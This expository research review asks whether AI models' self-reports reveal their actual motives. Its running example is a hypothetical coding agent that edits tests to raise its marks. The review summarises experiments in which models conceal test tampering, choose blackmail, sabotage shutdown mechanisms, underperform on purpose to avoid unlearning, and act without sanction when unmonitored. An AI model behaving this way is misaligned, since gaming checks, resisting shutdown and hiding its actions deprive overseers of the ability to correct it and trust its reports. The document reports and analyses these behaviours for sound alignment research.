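| Human rights | The product watches vehicles instead of people | 65% → 35% | 84% |
| Protecting investors | The file states that investors face no risk | 65% → 54% | 100% |
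| The law | The file states that the operations are lawful | 65% → 56% | 97% |

The model cited human rights least often, although the change that tested this motive, replacing people with vehicles, had the largest effect. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives instead, it put human rights first, so how well it seems to know its own motives depends on how they ask. The effects aren't quite comparable, though, because that replacement changes much more of the story than adding a statement about the law.

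Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the warning rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. But after the researchers removed several other reasons for a warning, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. Someone who ran only the first comparison would have concluded that the country didn't matter. The coding company should likewise test the agent's stated reason both with and without a mark at stake, because an agent with two sufficient reasons to edit will keep editing when one is removed.

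Aditya and Gerson also varied the email's recipient. The model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, new investors in 65%, a reporter in 29% and landlords in 11%. They conclude that it was protecting people who might lose money rather than objecting to surveillance in general. When they asked it about 70 runs in which it had warned investors, it chose that explanation over holding the company to account every time. Yet the statement that investors faced no risk lowered the rate by only 11 points, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to protect their money. Perhaps the model mostly includes a warning when the recipient could use it.

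### Changing a fact and editing the written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also remove a reason from that text while leaving the facts unchanged.

Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 a maths test, during which it found a note apparently written by a previous instance of itself. In the note, the earlier instance said it had swapped the hard questions for easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked on a form whether anything about the test seemed suspicious, R1 answered "no" in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, the figure dropped to 7.4%. The tampering and the reason for it were the same in both cases, so concern about weapons can't explain the difference. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates, 12.2% for its own and 16.6% for the employee's,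 which suggests that the difference wasn't simply due to R1 trusting its own notes more.

The researchers then kept R1's own note in the prompt and, as the model reasoned, repeatedly replaced any sentence about the previous instance with a newly generated one. With these edits, R1 concealed the tampering in 33.0% of runs. This had a smaller effect than changing the note's author, probably because R1 could still read who had written it. Editing the reasoning shows only whether the decision depends on those written words, so to learn whether it depends on a fact by any route, we can change the fact itself.

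*Thought Branches* (2025) studied models that sometimes decide to blackmail someone. When researchers removed sentences about self-preservation from the reasoning, the models rarely wrote them again, and the decision barely changed, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. These sentences therefore did little to cause the blackmail, but a threat to the model could still have influenced the decision in some other way.

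### Hints that a model doesn't mention

Researchers can also reverse this test by changing a fact and checking whether the model cites it. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the design is still common.

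Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a model can leave out a hint and still write down steps that matter. With three small models, they confirmed that at least 80% of the relevant explanations omitted the hint. They then split its effect in two. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model picks the hinted answer when it sees question x followed by reasoning c, and let xₕ and cₕ be the question with the hint and the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Then

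direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

Suppose the probability is 10% without a hint. If the probability rises to 25% when we add the hint but keep the old reasoning, the direct effect is 15 points. If it is 30% when we remove the hint but insert the reasoning the hint led to, the indirect effect is 20 points.

One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Its indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and every set of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. When the hint was an answer hidden in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger.

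Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models often omit hints because explanations have to be short. They drew many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For Gemma, one of the three models, this reached about 90% with 16 explanations of the professor hint. That is less reassuring than it sounds. If each explanation has an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

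1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%.

A company that reads one explanation per edit would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that luck would also have raised the figures for the other kinds of hint, and those figures barely rose. But the same would happen if the models almost never mentioned such hints.

The finding about indirect effects is more useful. Suppose the coding agent sees that a program will mark its work, writes "the expected value looks wrong", and then edits the test. That sentence may be a necessary step towards the edit. But if the agent would never have written it for a human reader, anyone who takes it as the agent's motive will be misled.

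### Offering models what they prefer

Researchers can also add a reason instead of removing one, by promising a model one of its stated preferences and measuring whether its work improves. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

Zhou and Ackerman first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, and the lives differed by religion, country or animal species. The fourth domain consisted of political policies. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices in each domain and used it to predict choices they had held back. Across the 28 rankings, accuracy averaged 0.944 and was never below 0.889. By this measure, each model had very consistent preferences.

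The same models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of entries in both orders, without seeing the promises.

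Over 8,400 comparisons, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A larger gap between the two outcomes in the ranking didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. The promise to save 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

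When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to do well, those entries won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. This suggests that the models had room to improve and that the judges could recognise better work. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. Entries with a harmful stated outcome won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated outcome.

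The models may not have believed the sponsor was real. The results for harmful outcomes partly address this objection, because models did worse work when an equally imaginary sponsor promised a harmful outcome. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that post-training had probably taught models to avoid, and a trained reluctance to help could lower the quality of the work whether or not a model believed the promise. The experiment also compared mostly good outcomes with one another, because even the low-ranked outcomes in three of the domains saved lives.

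It still seems to be strong evidence against treating the rankings as general motives. A general motive has to steer choices across different situations, and these preferences had no detectable effect on effort. They may have some influence elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice about donations is close to the original questions about outcomes, so the rankings and the advice may both reflect how a model talks about what is valuable. An aim that operates only when a model gives advice would produce the same pattern.

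### New beliefs and new instructions

The main weakness of all these experiments is that changing a prompt can do more than researchers intend. It may change what a model believes about its situation, or give it a new instruction that it would follow regardless of its motive.

The research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine they were running on. According to *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It might have been trying to survive, or just to finish the problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar set-up in which researchers varied the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the timing of the shutdown, running each version 1,000 times.

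| What the model learned about the shutdown | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the shutdown message | 7% |
| A warning that the message might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

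This measure is strict, since a model that looked at a file before complying counted as failing. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions.

Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions are a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. But the sentence about precedence is itself a new instruction, and a reader of the analysis objected that a model might see staying on as useful for its goals and still give more weight to an explicit order. The final version is more informative because it removes the conflict without ranking the instructions. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it, unlike a model that wanted to finish the problems. Still, Gemini may not have believed the shutdown was real. In a third of the runs where it had no prior warning and didn't comply at once,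 it considered in its reasoning whether the message was part of the puzzle.

The wording and placement of the instructions also matter. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance less than Google DeepMind's did, even when DeepMind tested them in its own set-up. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Across more than 100,000 trials in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

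A sentence meant to clarify the task can also fail to do so. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, describe an arithmetic test with documentation stating that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would undergo "unlearning", training to remove an ability. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, as if to protect itself. Its reasoning suggested that it often thought the user wanted it to do badly. When the researchers added a sentence saying they wanted to measure its maximum ability accurately, it still did badly in 34.9% of runs, sometimes quoting the new sentence and then arguing its way around it.

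A larger set of changes worked much better. Gerson and Aditya removed a line about deciding whether to deploy the model, lengthened the documentation, and moved the consequences into a list of past changes, with a note that they still applied but models shouldn't see them. R1's rate fell from 60.5% to 4.2% and o3's from 31.6% to zero. They conclude that confusion had caused all of the behaviour. That seems too strong, because models may also pay less attention to a threat buried in a longer document, so a weak wish to avoid unlearning could have disappeared along with the confusion. In their other article, the researchers are less confident about o3, whose full reasoning they couldn't read.

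In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) switched 12 features of a situation on and off at random, so that their results would depend less on any single combination of facts. They tested 23 models in 11 settings and measured how often the models did things their operators wouldn't approve of. Six features, such as whether anyone was monitoring the model, were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. The other six, such as the date or an instruction to consult people when uncertain, didn't change such a model's incentives. The two groups of features explained roughly equal shares of the changes in behaviour.

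*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a study by the government institute UK AISI, found that a conflict between the model's goals and its operators' goals was one of the strongest strategic features, raising the rate of unsanctioned acts by a factor of roughly 1.5. The institute says it doesn't know why. The models may have been pursuing their own goals, or the conflict may just have drawn their attention to an opportunity. Switching the features at random keeps one odd combination from deciding the result, but each feature can still change several of the model's beliefs at once.

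The coding company's notice that nobody will record the mark has the same flaw. The agent may infer that the task is only an exercise, or that someone is testing it. The company could also lower the mark from 50 points to 1, or award it for a different part of the work, and check the agent's reasoning each time for unintended readings. If editing falls in every version, marks become a more convincing explanation for it. All these versions still work through what the agent reads, though, and changing its internal activations would avoid that.

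## Do reports and actions depend on the same internal state?

Researchers can also change a model without giving it anything to read. As a model processes a fragment of text, it holds a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which each layer adjusts in turn. *Activation steering* adds another list of numbers to the activations between layers, and the remaining layers then run as usual. Researchers call the added list a *direction*, because a list of numbers can represent an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A common way to find a direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as descriptions of bold people and of cautious people, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's.

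Steering suits this question because researchers can make the same internal change while a model fills in a questionnaire and while it acts. If one internal state governs both its self-reports and its actions, changing that state should change both. A prompt is less suitable because its meaning may depend on the task. A model may process "Be bold" as advice about strategy when it is playing a game, but as a remark about personality when it is rating itself.

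A simplified model shows what can happen. Let h be the list of activations, and suppose the model's answers about itself depend on r·h and its choices on b·h, where r and b are fixed lists and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If we add α copies of a direction v, then

change in report = α(r·v),

change in behaviour = α(b·v).

A direction can therefore move both, only one of them, or neither.

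### The same push during a questionnaire and a game

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four small open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They measured behaviour with two games. In Han and colleagues' card game, turning over more cards means taking more risk. In the other game, the model chose how many times to pump a balloon. Each pump earned money, but the balloon would burst at an unknown point and wipe out the gains.

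The self-reports came from a Big Five questionnaire that never mentions risk and a survey that asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things. The Big Five answers were combined into a single risk score using the profile of people who take many risks. These people tend to be more outgoing and open to experience than others, and less agreeable, conscientious and neurotic.

They built directions in nine ways, which fall into four families. The table gives the typical effect of each family, divided by the standard deviation of the effects of random directions.

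| Source of the direction | Ways of building it | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game, such as "Take maximum risks" | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk survey) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions without any mention of risk | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

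An effect counted only if it went the intended way and lay more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the random average. Five ways of building a direction from trait descriptions, tried on four models and two games, gave 40 combinations for behaviour, and none passed. On the two questionnaires, 31 of 40 combinations passed. Directions built from the model's own choices passed in all 16 combinations for behaviour but barely moved the self-reports.

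Changing the steering strength made little difference to this pattern. Kocielnik and colleagues scaled each direction by how much the model's activations normally vary along it in the task, then tried from half to eight times the standard amount. Trait directions still didn't reliably affect behaviour. Putting the same trait descriptions into the prompt instead had much larger effects, but again mostly on the self-reports.

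The games are a weak measure of behaviour because the model only names a number of cards or pumps, much like the written actions in Shen and colleagues' work. The balloon scores are also based on only about 4% of the models' probability, the share they gave to answers in the expected format. Even so, if a single risk-taking state produced everything the models said about risk, a direction that strongly changed their answers on one form should have had some effect on the number of cards.

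### Removing the words from a direction

Only directions built from instructions moved both behaviour (passing in 11 of 16 combinations) and self-report (24 of 32). They looked like the best candidates for a shared state, but one of the instructions read "Flip as many cards as possible", so its direction might simply have pushed the model toward large numbers.

To check, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve further directions for such surface features, including quantities, the wording of the task and the format of the answer. They then removed these from the steering direction. If q is a surface direction of length 1, the cleaned version of v is

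v − (v·q)q.

For example, removing (0, 1) from (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.6, 0).

The cleaned instruction directions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour and no longer passed the threshold at any dose. They kept about 65% of their effect on self-reports. So the part of the direction that changed how many cards the model turned was largely different from the part that changed how it described itself.

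This control may be too strict. Taking more risk in the card game means turning more cards, so removing "more" from a direction may also remove some of the risk-taking. But directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on behaviour after the same removal, so the control doesn't remove everything that affects the game.

### Separate directions can still share a cause

Kocielnik and colleagues also found that the directions that changed behaviour were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to those that changed self-reports. When they removed from a direction whatever it shared with the families that changed the other outcome, it kept between 92% and 102% of its effect.

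On its own, this is weak evidence for separate aims. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 mutually orthogonal directions that made a model write code. We wouldn't conclude that the model had 800 separate aims. In the risk study, the instruction directions and the choice directions were largely separate, although both changed behaviour. But when the researchers erased one set's components from the model's activations at every layer, the other set kept only 61% or 40% of its effect, depending on which set was erased. Directions that are separate where researchers add them can apparently work through some of the same later steps.

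It is more informative that a direction moved one outcome and left the other alone. The researchers showed how far this independence goes by combining a direction B that moves behaviour with a direction S that moves self-report,

(1 − β)B + sβS,

where β sets the balance between the two and s is +1 or −1. With s = +1, reported and actual risk-taking moved the same way 91% of the time. With s = −1, they moved in opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could describe itself as more cautious while it turned over more cards.

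Steering along these combinations shows what can change an output, but not what usually does. In the simplified model, let r = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The direction (1, 1) then raises both outcomes, while (−1, 1) raises one and lowers the other. Suppose the model has a single appetite for risk, which always changes its activations along (1, 1). Its reports and actions would agree perfectly in everyday use, yet researchers could still make them disagree by steering along (−1, 1). To learn what usually changes the outputs, researchers would have to record the activations along B and S over many ordinary conversations and see whether they rise and fall together.

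### Does this mean one aim or several?

The results are consistent with several aims, where one internal state produces the model's choices in a game and another produces what it says about itself. They are also consistent with a single aim and a self-report that draws on general knowledge. A description of an adventurous person may lead the model to sound like a different sort of speaker and fill in the form as that speaker would. This process need not involve the state that determines how many cards the model turns over in the game.

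The model's behaviour didn't seem to depend on a single risk variable. Directions derived from its choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. In one set of runs, a direction from the balloon game shifted the log-odds of pumping many times by 1.63, but the log-odds of turning many cards by only 0.03. If the model had a general appetite for risk, we would expect much more of the effect to carry over.

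However, the direction derived from the card game might represent "this is a favourable game" rather than "I like risk". The researchers ranked versions of the game by how many cards the model expected to turn, then compared the activations for the top and bottom halves. The versions differed in the number of loss cards and the size of the gains and losses, so the model presumably turned more cards when the odds were good. If the direction represents a favourable game, adding it would make the model turn more cards without changing its behaviour in the balloon task or its self-description, which is what happened. A model with one steady attitude to risk could show this pattern, because only its belief about the game would have changed.

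The coding company would face the same problem if it compared the agent's activations in tasks where it edits tests with those in tasks where it doesn't. The resulting direction might only represent "a program will mark this". The company would do better to run one task many times with the same prompt, then compare the runs that end in an edit with those that end in an honest repair. Who marks the work can't explain a difference between these runs, though what the agent has just written still may. The company could build one such direction from program-marked tasks and another from human-read tasks, then test each on both kinds of task.

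| Steering result | Misdescribed single motive | Plural aims |
|---|---|---|
| Program-marked direction, effect on cheating in human-read tasks | Clear change | Little change |
| Human-read direction, effect on cheating in program-marked tasks | Clear change | Little change |
| Program-marked direction, effect on "I aim for correct code" | Little change | Little change |
| Human-read direction, effect on "I aim for correct code" | Little change | Clear change |

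Unlike the risk study, this experiment could decide between the two explanations, because it removes the most obvious difference between the tasks before testing whether a direction carries over from one to the other. If both tasks depend on one variable, the direction should also pass the proportionality test described earlier. A positive result would be stronger evidence than a negative one, because the company might fail to find a direction that works in both settings even if one exists.

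The agent's beliefs can also confound a steering test. Steering along a direction might increase cheating by making the agent think the reader is careless, so the company should repeat its question about the reader while it steers the agent.

### Can a model tell that someone has changed its activations?

A report is informative about an aim only if the model has *introspective access*, a causal route from the internal state to the report that doesn't run only through public text or the model's earlier output. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for this route using *concept injection*. He told Claude models that a researcher could put "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they noticed anything and, if so, what it was. In some trials, he added the direction for a concept such as bread to the activations.

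According to the press report *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*, the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, correctly named the injected concept in at most 20% of trials. When asked whether anything unusual was happening, Opus 4.1 succeeded in 42% of trials. The effect disappeared when the concept was injected at too early or too late a layer.

A correct answer is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems, because adding the direction for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" about anything. The model could therefore say yes for one reason and name the concept for another. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated these two reasons by repeating the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, excluding garbled and irrelevant answers.

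At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 13.9% of trials at any layer, and Qwen's best naming rate came from a different layer than its best detection rate. Without an injection, Qwen raised no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama none in 50, but those samples are too small to rule out a 5% false-alarm rate.

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. Excluding "apple", the wrong guesses still tended towards concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If a model had partial access to an injected "bread", we might expect it to guess related words such as "cake" or "flour" instead. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then make up what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson's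 shoppers made up reasons for their choice of stockings.

Two further experiments support this. In one, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the injected concept, so that it appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. This hint improved naming more than detection at every layer. In the other, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, and the model then named the concept far less often. Correct names therefore seem to come mostly from the steering itself or from visible clues.

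Even the detection rates overstate how often Qwen detected an injected thought, because it also said yes to control questions. At many layers, it said yes just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At one of the better layers, it claimed in 29% of coherent answers to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often than that when asked whether it had received an injected thought itself, so some detection remains after these controls.

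A model that could notice an injected concept but not identify it would be no better at telling us whether it wants high marks or correct code. An injected concept disturbs the model's normal operation, while an aim is a constant part of it.

### Is noticing an anomaly a form of introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models respond specifically to their internal state. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B, which could detect real injections, often classified these trials as injections when it had to choose between an injection and no change. When it could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, it did little better than chance. Gemma-27B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

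Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model had to predict labels computed from its own activations. Researchers had computed a label for each of many sentences, shown the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. A simple classifier that saw only the input did about as well as the models, so their success doesn't show that they had access to their activations. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the models again did no better than an outside observer. When Singh and colleagues used labels that no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always giving the most common answer.

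Singh and colleagues also argue more generally that a report isn't introspective just because it depends on the model's internal state, since everything a language model writes depends on its activations. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its internal state to answer, but we don't say that it is introspecting. They argue that introspection in the strong sense needs a second process that takes the process producing the answer as its subject and can fail separately from it, for instance by giving a correct answer with misplaced confidence. Establishing that there is such a process takes evidence about the mechanism, because no pattern of answers is enough.

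That argument seems right about the strong sense, but we can still learn about the coding agent's aim if its report depends on the aim and would change if the aim did. Whether that dependence runs through a separate monitoring process matters more for theories of mind than for the company. The experimental objection does matter to the company, because it concerns whether the report depends on the agent's internal state at all.

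Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that a model can't solve from the text alone. The prompt lists ten words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The prompt is identical whichever word they pick, and only the first fragment of the model's output counts, so it can't use its own writing as a clue.

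Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3-4B found the right position in 54% of injected trials, LLaMA-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. Injecting random directions of the same size brought accuracy below chance, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the results. Accuracy was also poor when the researchers replaced a word in the list with the concept's name and injected nothing.

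Zou and colleagues then looked for the mechanism among the models' attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two router heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers injected a concept at one word but redirected the router heads' attention to another, the model most often reported the other word.

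This is the clearest of these demonstrations that an internal change can cause a report about itself. The results overstate how well the models usually do this, since Zou and colleagues tuned the layer and strength of the injection and kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. LLaMA also reported changes that weren't there, answering "none" in only 63% of the trials without an injection. And the models reported where the change was, which is much less than reporting what it meant. Nobody has shown that anything like an aim can cause a report in this way.

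### Do deciding and reporting use the same parts of the model?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, look for a route from a model's preferences to its self-reports. They say a self-report should match what the model does (*faithfulness*) and come from the same cause as the behaviour (*grounding*), so a lucky guess can be faithful without being grounded.

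Their models learned to choose on behalf of invented or fictional characters, each with random preferences. Prometheus, for instance, might care a great deal about a hotel's noise level and little about its age. Each option x has five attributes, and its value to the character is

U(x) = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₅z₅,

where zᵢ is attribute i on a scale from 0 to 1 and pᵢ is its weight for that character. The training data contained only choices between pairs of options. Because the weights were random, common sense about hotels was no help in reporting them.

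In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and compared its answers with weights they had inferred from its choices. After 1,000 training steps, one model, Qwen3-32B, made choices that correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had not trained the model to report anything.

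When Atkinson and colleagues switched off parts of what the model had learned, the more faithful version turned out to store the preferences five or six layers earlier. They suggest that a preference must be stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce verbal reports to use it. A smaller model, which reported badly after ordinary training, became much more faithful when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. This offers a mechanical explanation for a misdescribed single motive. The coding agent's wish for marks could steer its actions from a layer too late to inform its self-description.

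The researchers then proposed a test that doesn't require checking the report. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character, by adding a small set of weights called an adapter to either the early or the late version. They estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the model's decisions and how much it contributed to the model's reports. The cosine between the two resulting lists of scores measures how much deciding and reporting use the same parts. It averaged 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones.

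These scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested them by intervening on the adapter. They kept only the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that the two tasks share computation in those models, and it bears more directly on our question than whether a model can detect an injected concept such as "bread".

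The measure can't yet show whether an individual model is faithful. Scores among the faithful models had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a faithful model one standard deviation below average would score 0.08, the same as a typical unfaithful model. The comparison is also flawed because every faithful model came from the late version and every unfaithful one from the early version, so the scores may partly reflect other differences between the two versions. A check across 100 characters within the early version avoids this problem, but the correlation it found between shared computation and faithfulness was only about 0.20, barely distinguishable from zero.

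A high score is better evidence that a report depends on the agent's aim than that the report is true. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as sufficient evidence that a report is faithful, and a low score as weak evidence either way. The first claim seems too strong when an agent deliberately misreports its aim. Such an agent uses its knowledge of the aim to produce the false report, so its decisions and reports could share much of their computation.

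For the coding agent, the company would compare the parts of the model that produce the statement "I aim for correct code" with the parts that produce its choices in each setting. If the agent has several aims, the statement should share more parts with its decisions on tasks that people read than on tasks that a program marks. If it has a single motive and misdescribes it because of poor access, the statement should share few parts with either. The company would first need a way to isolate the parts that carry the aim. Atkinson and colleagues already had one, because they had put each character's preferences into a separate adapter.

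## Do a model's reports predict its choices in new situations?

A company that can't isolate the parts of its agent responsible for an aim can still test the agent's self-reports as forecasts. It asks the agent in one conversation what it would do in a new kind of task, runs that task in many separate conversations, and compares the answer with the agent's choices. The task should call for an *out-of-distribution choice*, meaning one made in a kind of situation unlike those that the report or any rival hypothesis was based on. Otherwise the forecast may only restate behavior already in the logs.

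A correct forecast isn't enough, because an outsider might have made it too, as Nisbett and Wilson argued about people. With language models, the company can easily get two outside forecasts. It can ask the same agent what "a capable AI agent" would do, and it can ask other models what they would do themselves. If either answer predicts the agent's choices as well as the agent's own report does, the report is a *generic self-description*, which fits AI assistants in general as well as it fits this one.

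Forecasts can also help show how many aims a model has. Suppose the coding agent says it edits a test only when the test is mistaken, while an outsider who has read the logs thinks it edits a test whenever that would raise its mark. Both would predict an edit when the test is mistaken, because even an attentive reader would approve of correcting it. The rates below are invented.

| Who marks the work | The test is | Agent's report | Outsider's forecast | Edits if it has one aim | Edits if it has two |
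|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reader | mistaken | edit | edit | 85% | 85% |
| Attentive reader | right | no edit | no edit | 10% | 5% |
| Careless reader | mistaken | edit | edit | 85% | 85% |
| Careless reader | right | no edit | edit | 75% | 5% |
| Program | mistaken | edit | edit | 90% | 90% |
| Program | right | no edit | edit | 88% | 88% |

The agent's report and the outsider's forecast disagree only when the test is right and either a careless reader or a program marks the work. If the agent wants only marks, the outsider's forecast is correct in both cases. If the agent has two aims, its report is correct about the careless reader and the outsider's forecast is correct about the program.

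An overall score would hide most of this. If we count "edit" as 1 and "no edit" as 0, the correlation between the report and the editing rates is 0.51 for the agent with one aim and 0.70 for the agent with two. A report can be wrong wherever the two aims conflict and still get a respectable score, because wanting marks and wanting correct code lead to the same choice in the other settings.

Even if the report is right about the careless reader, that doesn't show that the agent knows its own aim, because anyone could have made the same predictions by assuming that coding agents edit only mistaken tests.

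### Models as forecasters of their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison with twelve models on nine evaluations. Three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, appear twice, with and without written reasoning, so there are really nine. The evaluations measure how often a model

- gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees,
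- picks a wrong answer that earns more points,
- treats applicants differently by age, sex or race,
- uses a forbidden tool under pressure,
- lies under pressure,
- breaks an airline's rules for an insistent customer,
- hands such a customer over to a human,
- blackmails someone, leaks secrets or lets someone die when its goals are under threat,
- answers factual questions correctly, which serves as a comparison.

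Each evaluation has several conditions. In the evaluation of giving up correct answers, the conditions are academic subjects, with 23 in the final test. The forecaster predicts a rate for each condition, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A forecaster who gives the same rate for every condition scores zero. The table shows the averages across models and evaluations.

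| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from the same description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
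| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Given only a description, the models barely predicted their own choices. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would give up correct answers 0% of the time in every subject. Showing the models the exact items helped, but it helped just as much when they were asked about AI agents in general. Asking a model about itself instead is unlikely to improve the predictions by more than 0.03 (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.10 to +0.03), and it made the answers more flattering.

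These correlations look low, but even a perfect forecaster wouldn't reach 1, because the measured rates contain chance. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a *noise ceiling*, the correlation that a perfect forecaster would achieve. They did this by simulation, but a simple version is

ceiling = √[V / (V + p(1 − p)/n)],

where V is the variance of the true rates across conditions, p is a typical rate and n is the number of trials per condition. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around 50%, the ceiling is about 0.67 with 20 trials per condition and about 0.9 with 100. The researchers dropped a model's results on an evaluation when the ceiling fell below about 0.71, or when the model never showed the behaviour at all. That left 93 of 108 combinations. The models' forecasts from the exact items typically reached only 27% of the ceiling, and other models'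 measured behaviour reached 69%, so noise isn't the main reason that the self-forecasts did badly.

### How large is the self-advantage?

The 0.35 for other models' answers gives too bad an impression of the models' own answers, which scored 0.24, because averaging removes errors. If k forecasts each correlate with the behaviour at r and with one another at s, their average correlates with the behaviour at

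r√[k / (1 + (k − 1)s)].

Ten forecasts with r = 0.25 and s = 0.5 would give 0.34. So the other models could have reached about 0.35 together even if each was no better individually.

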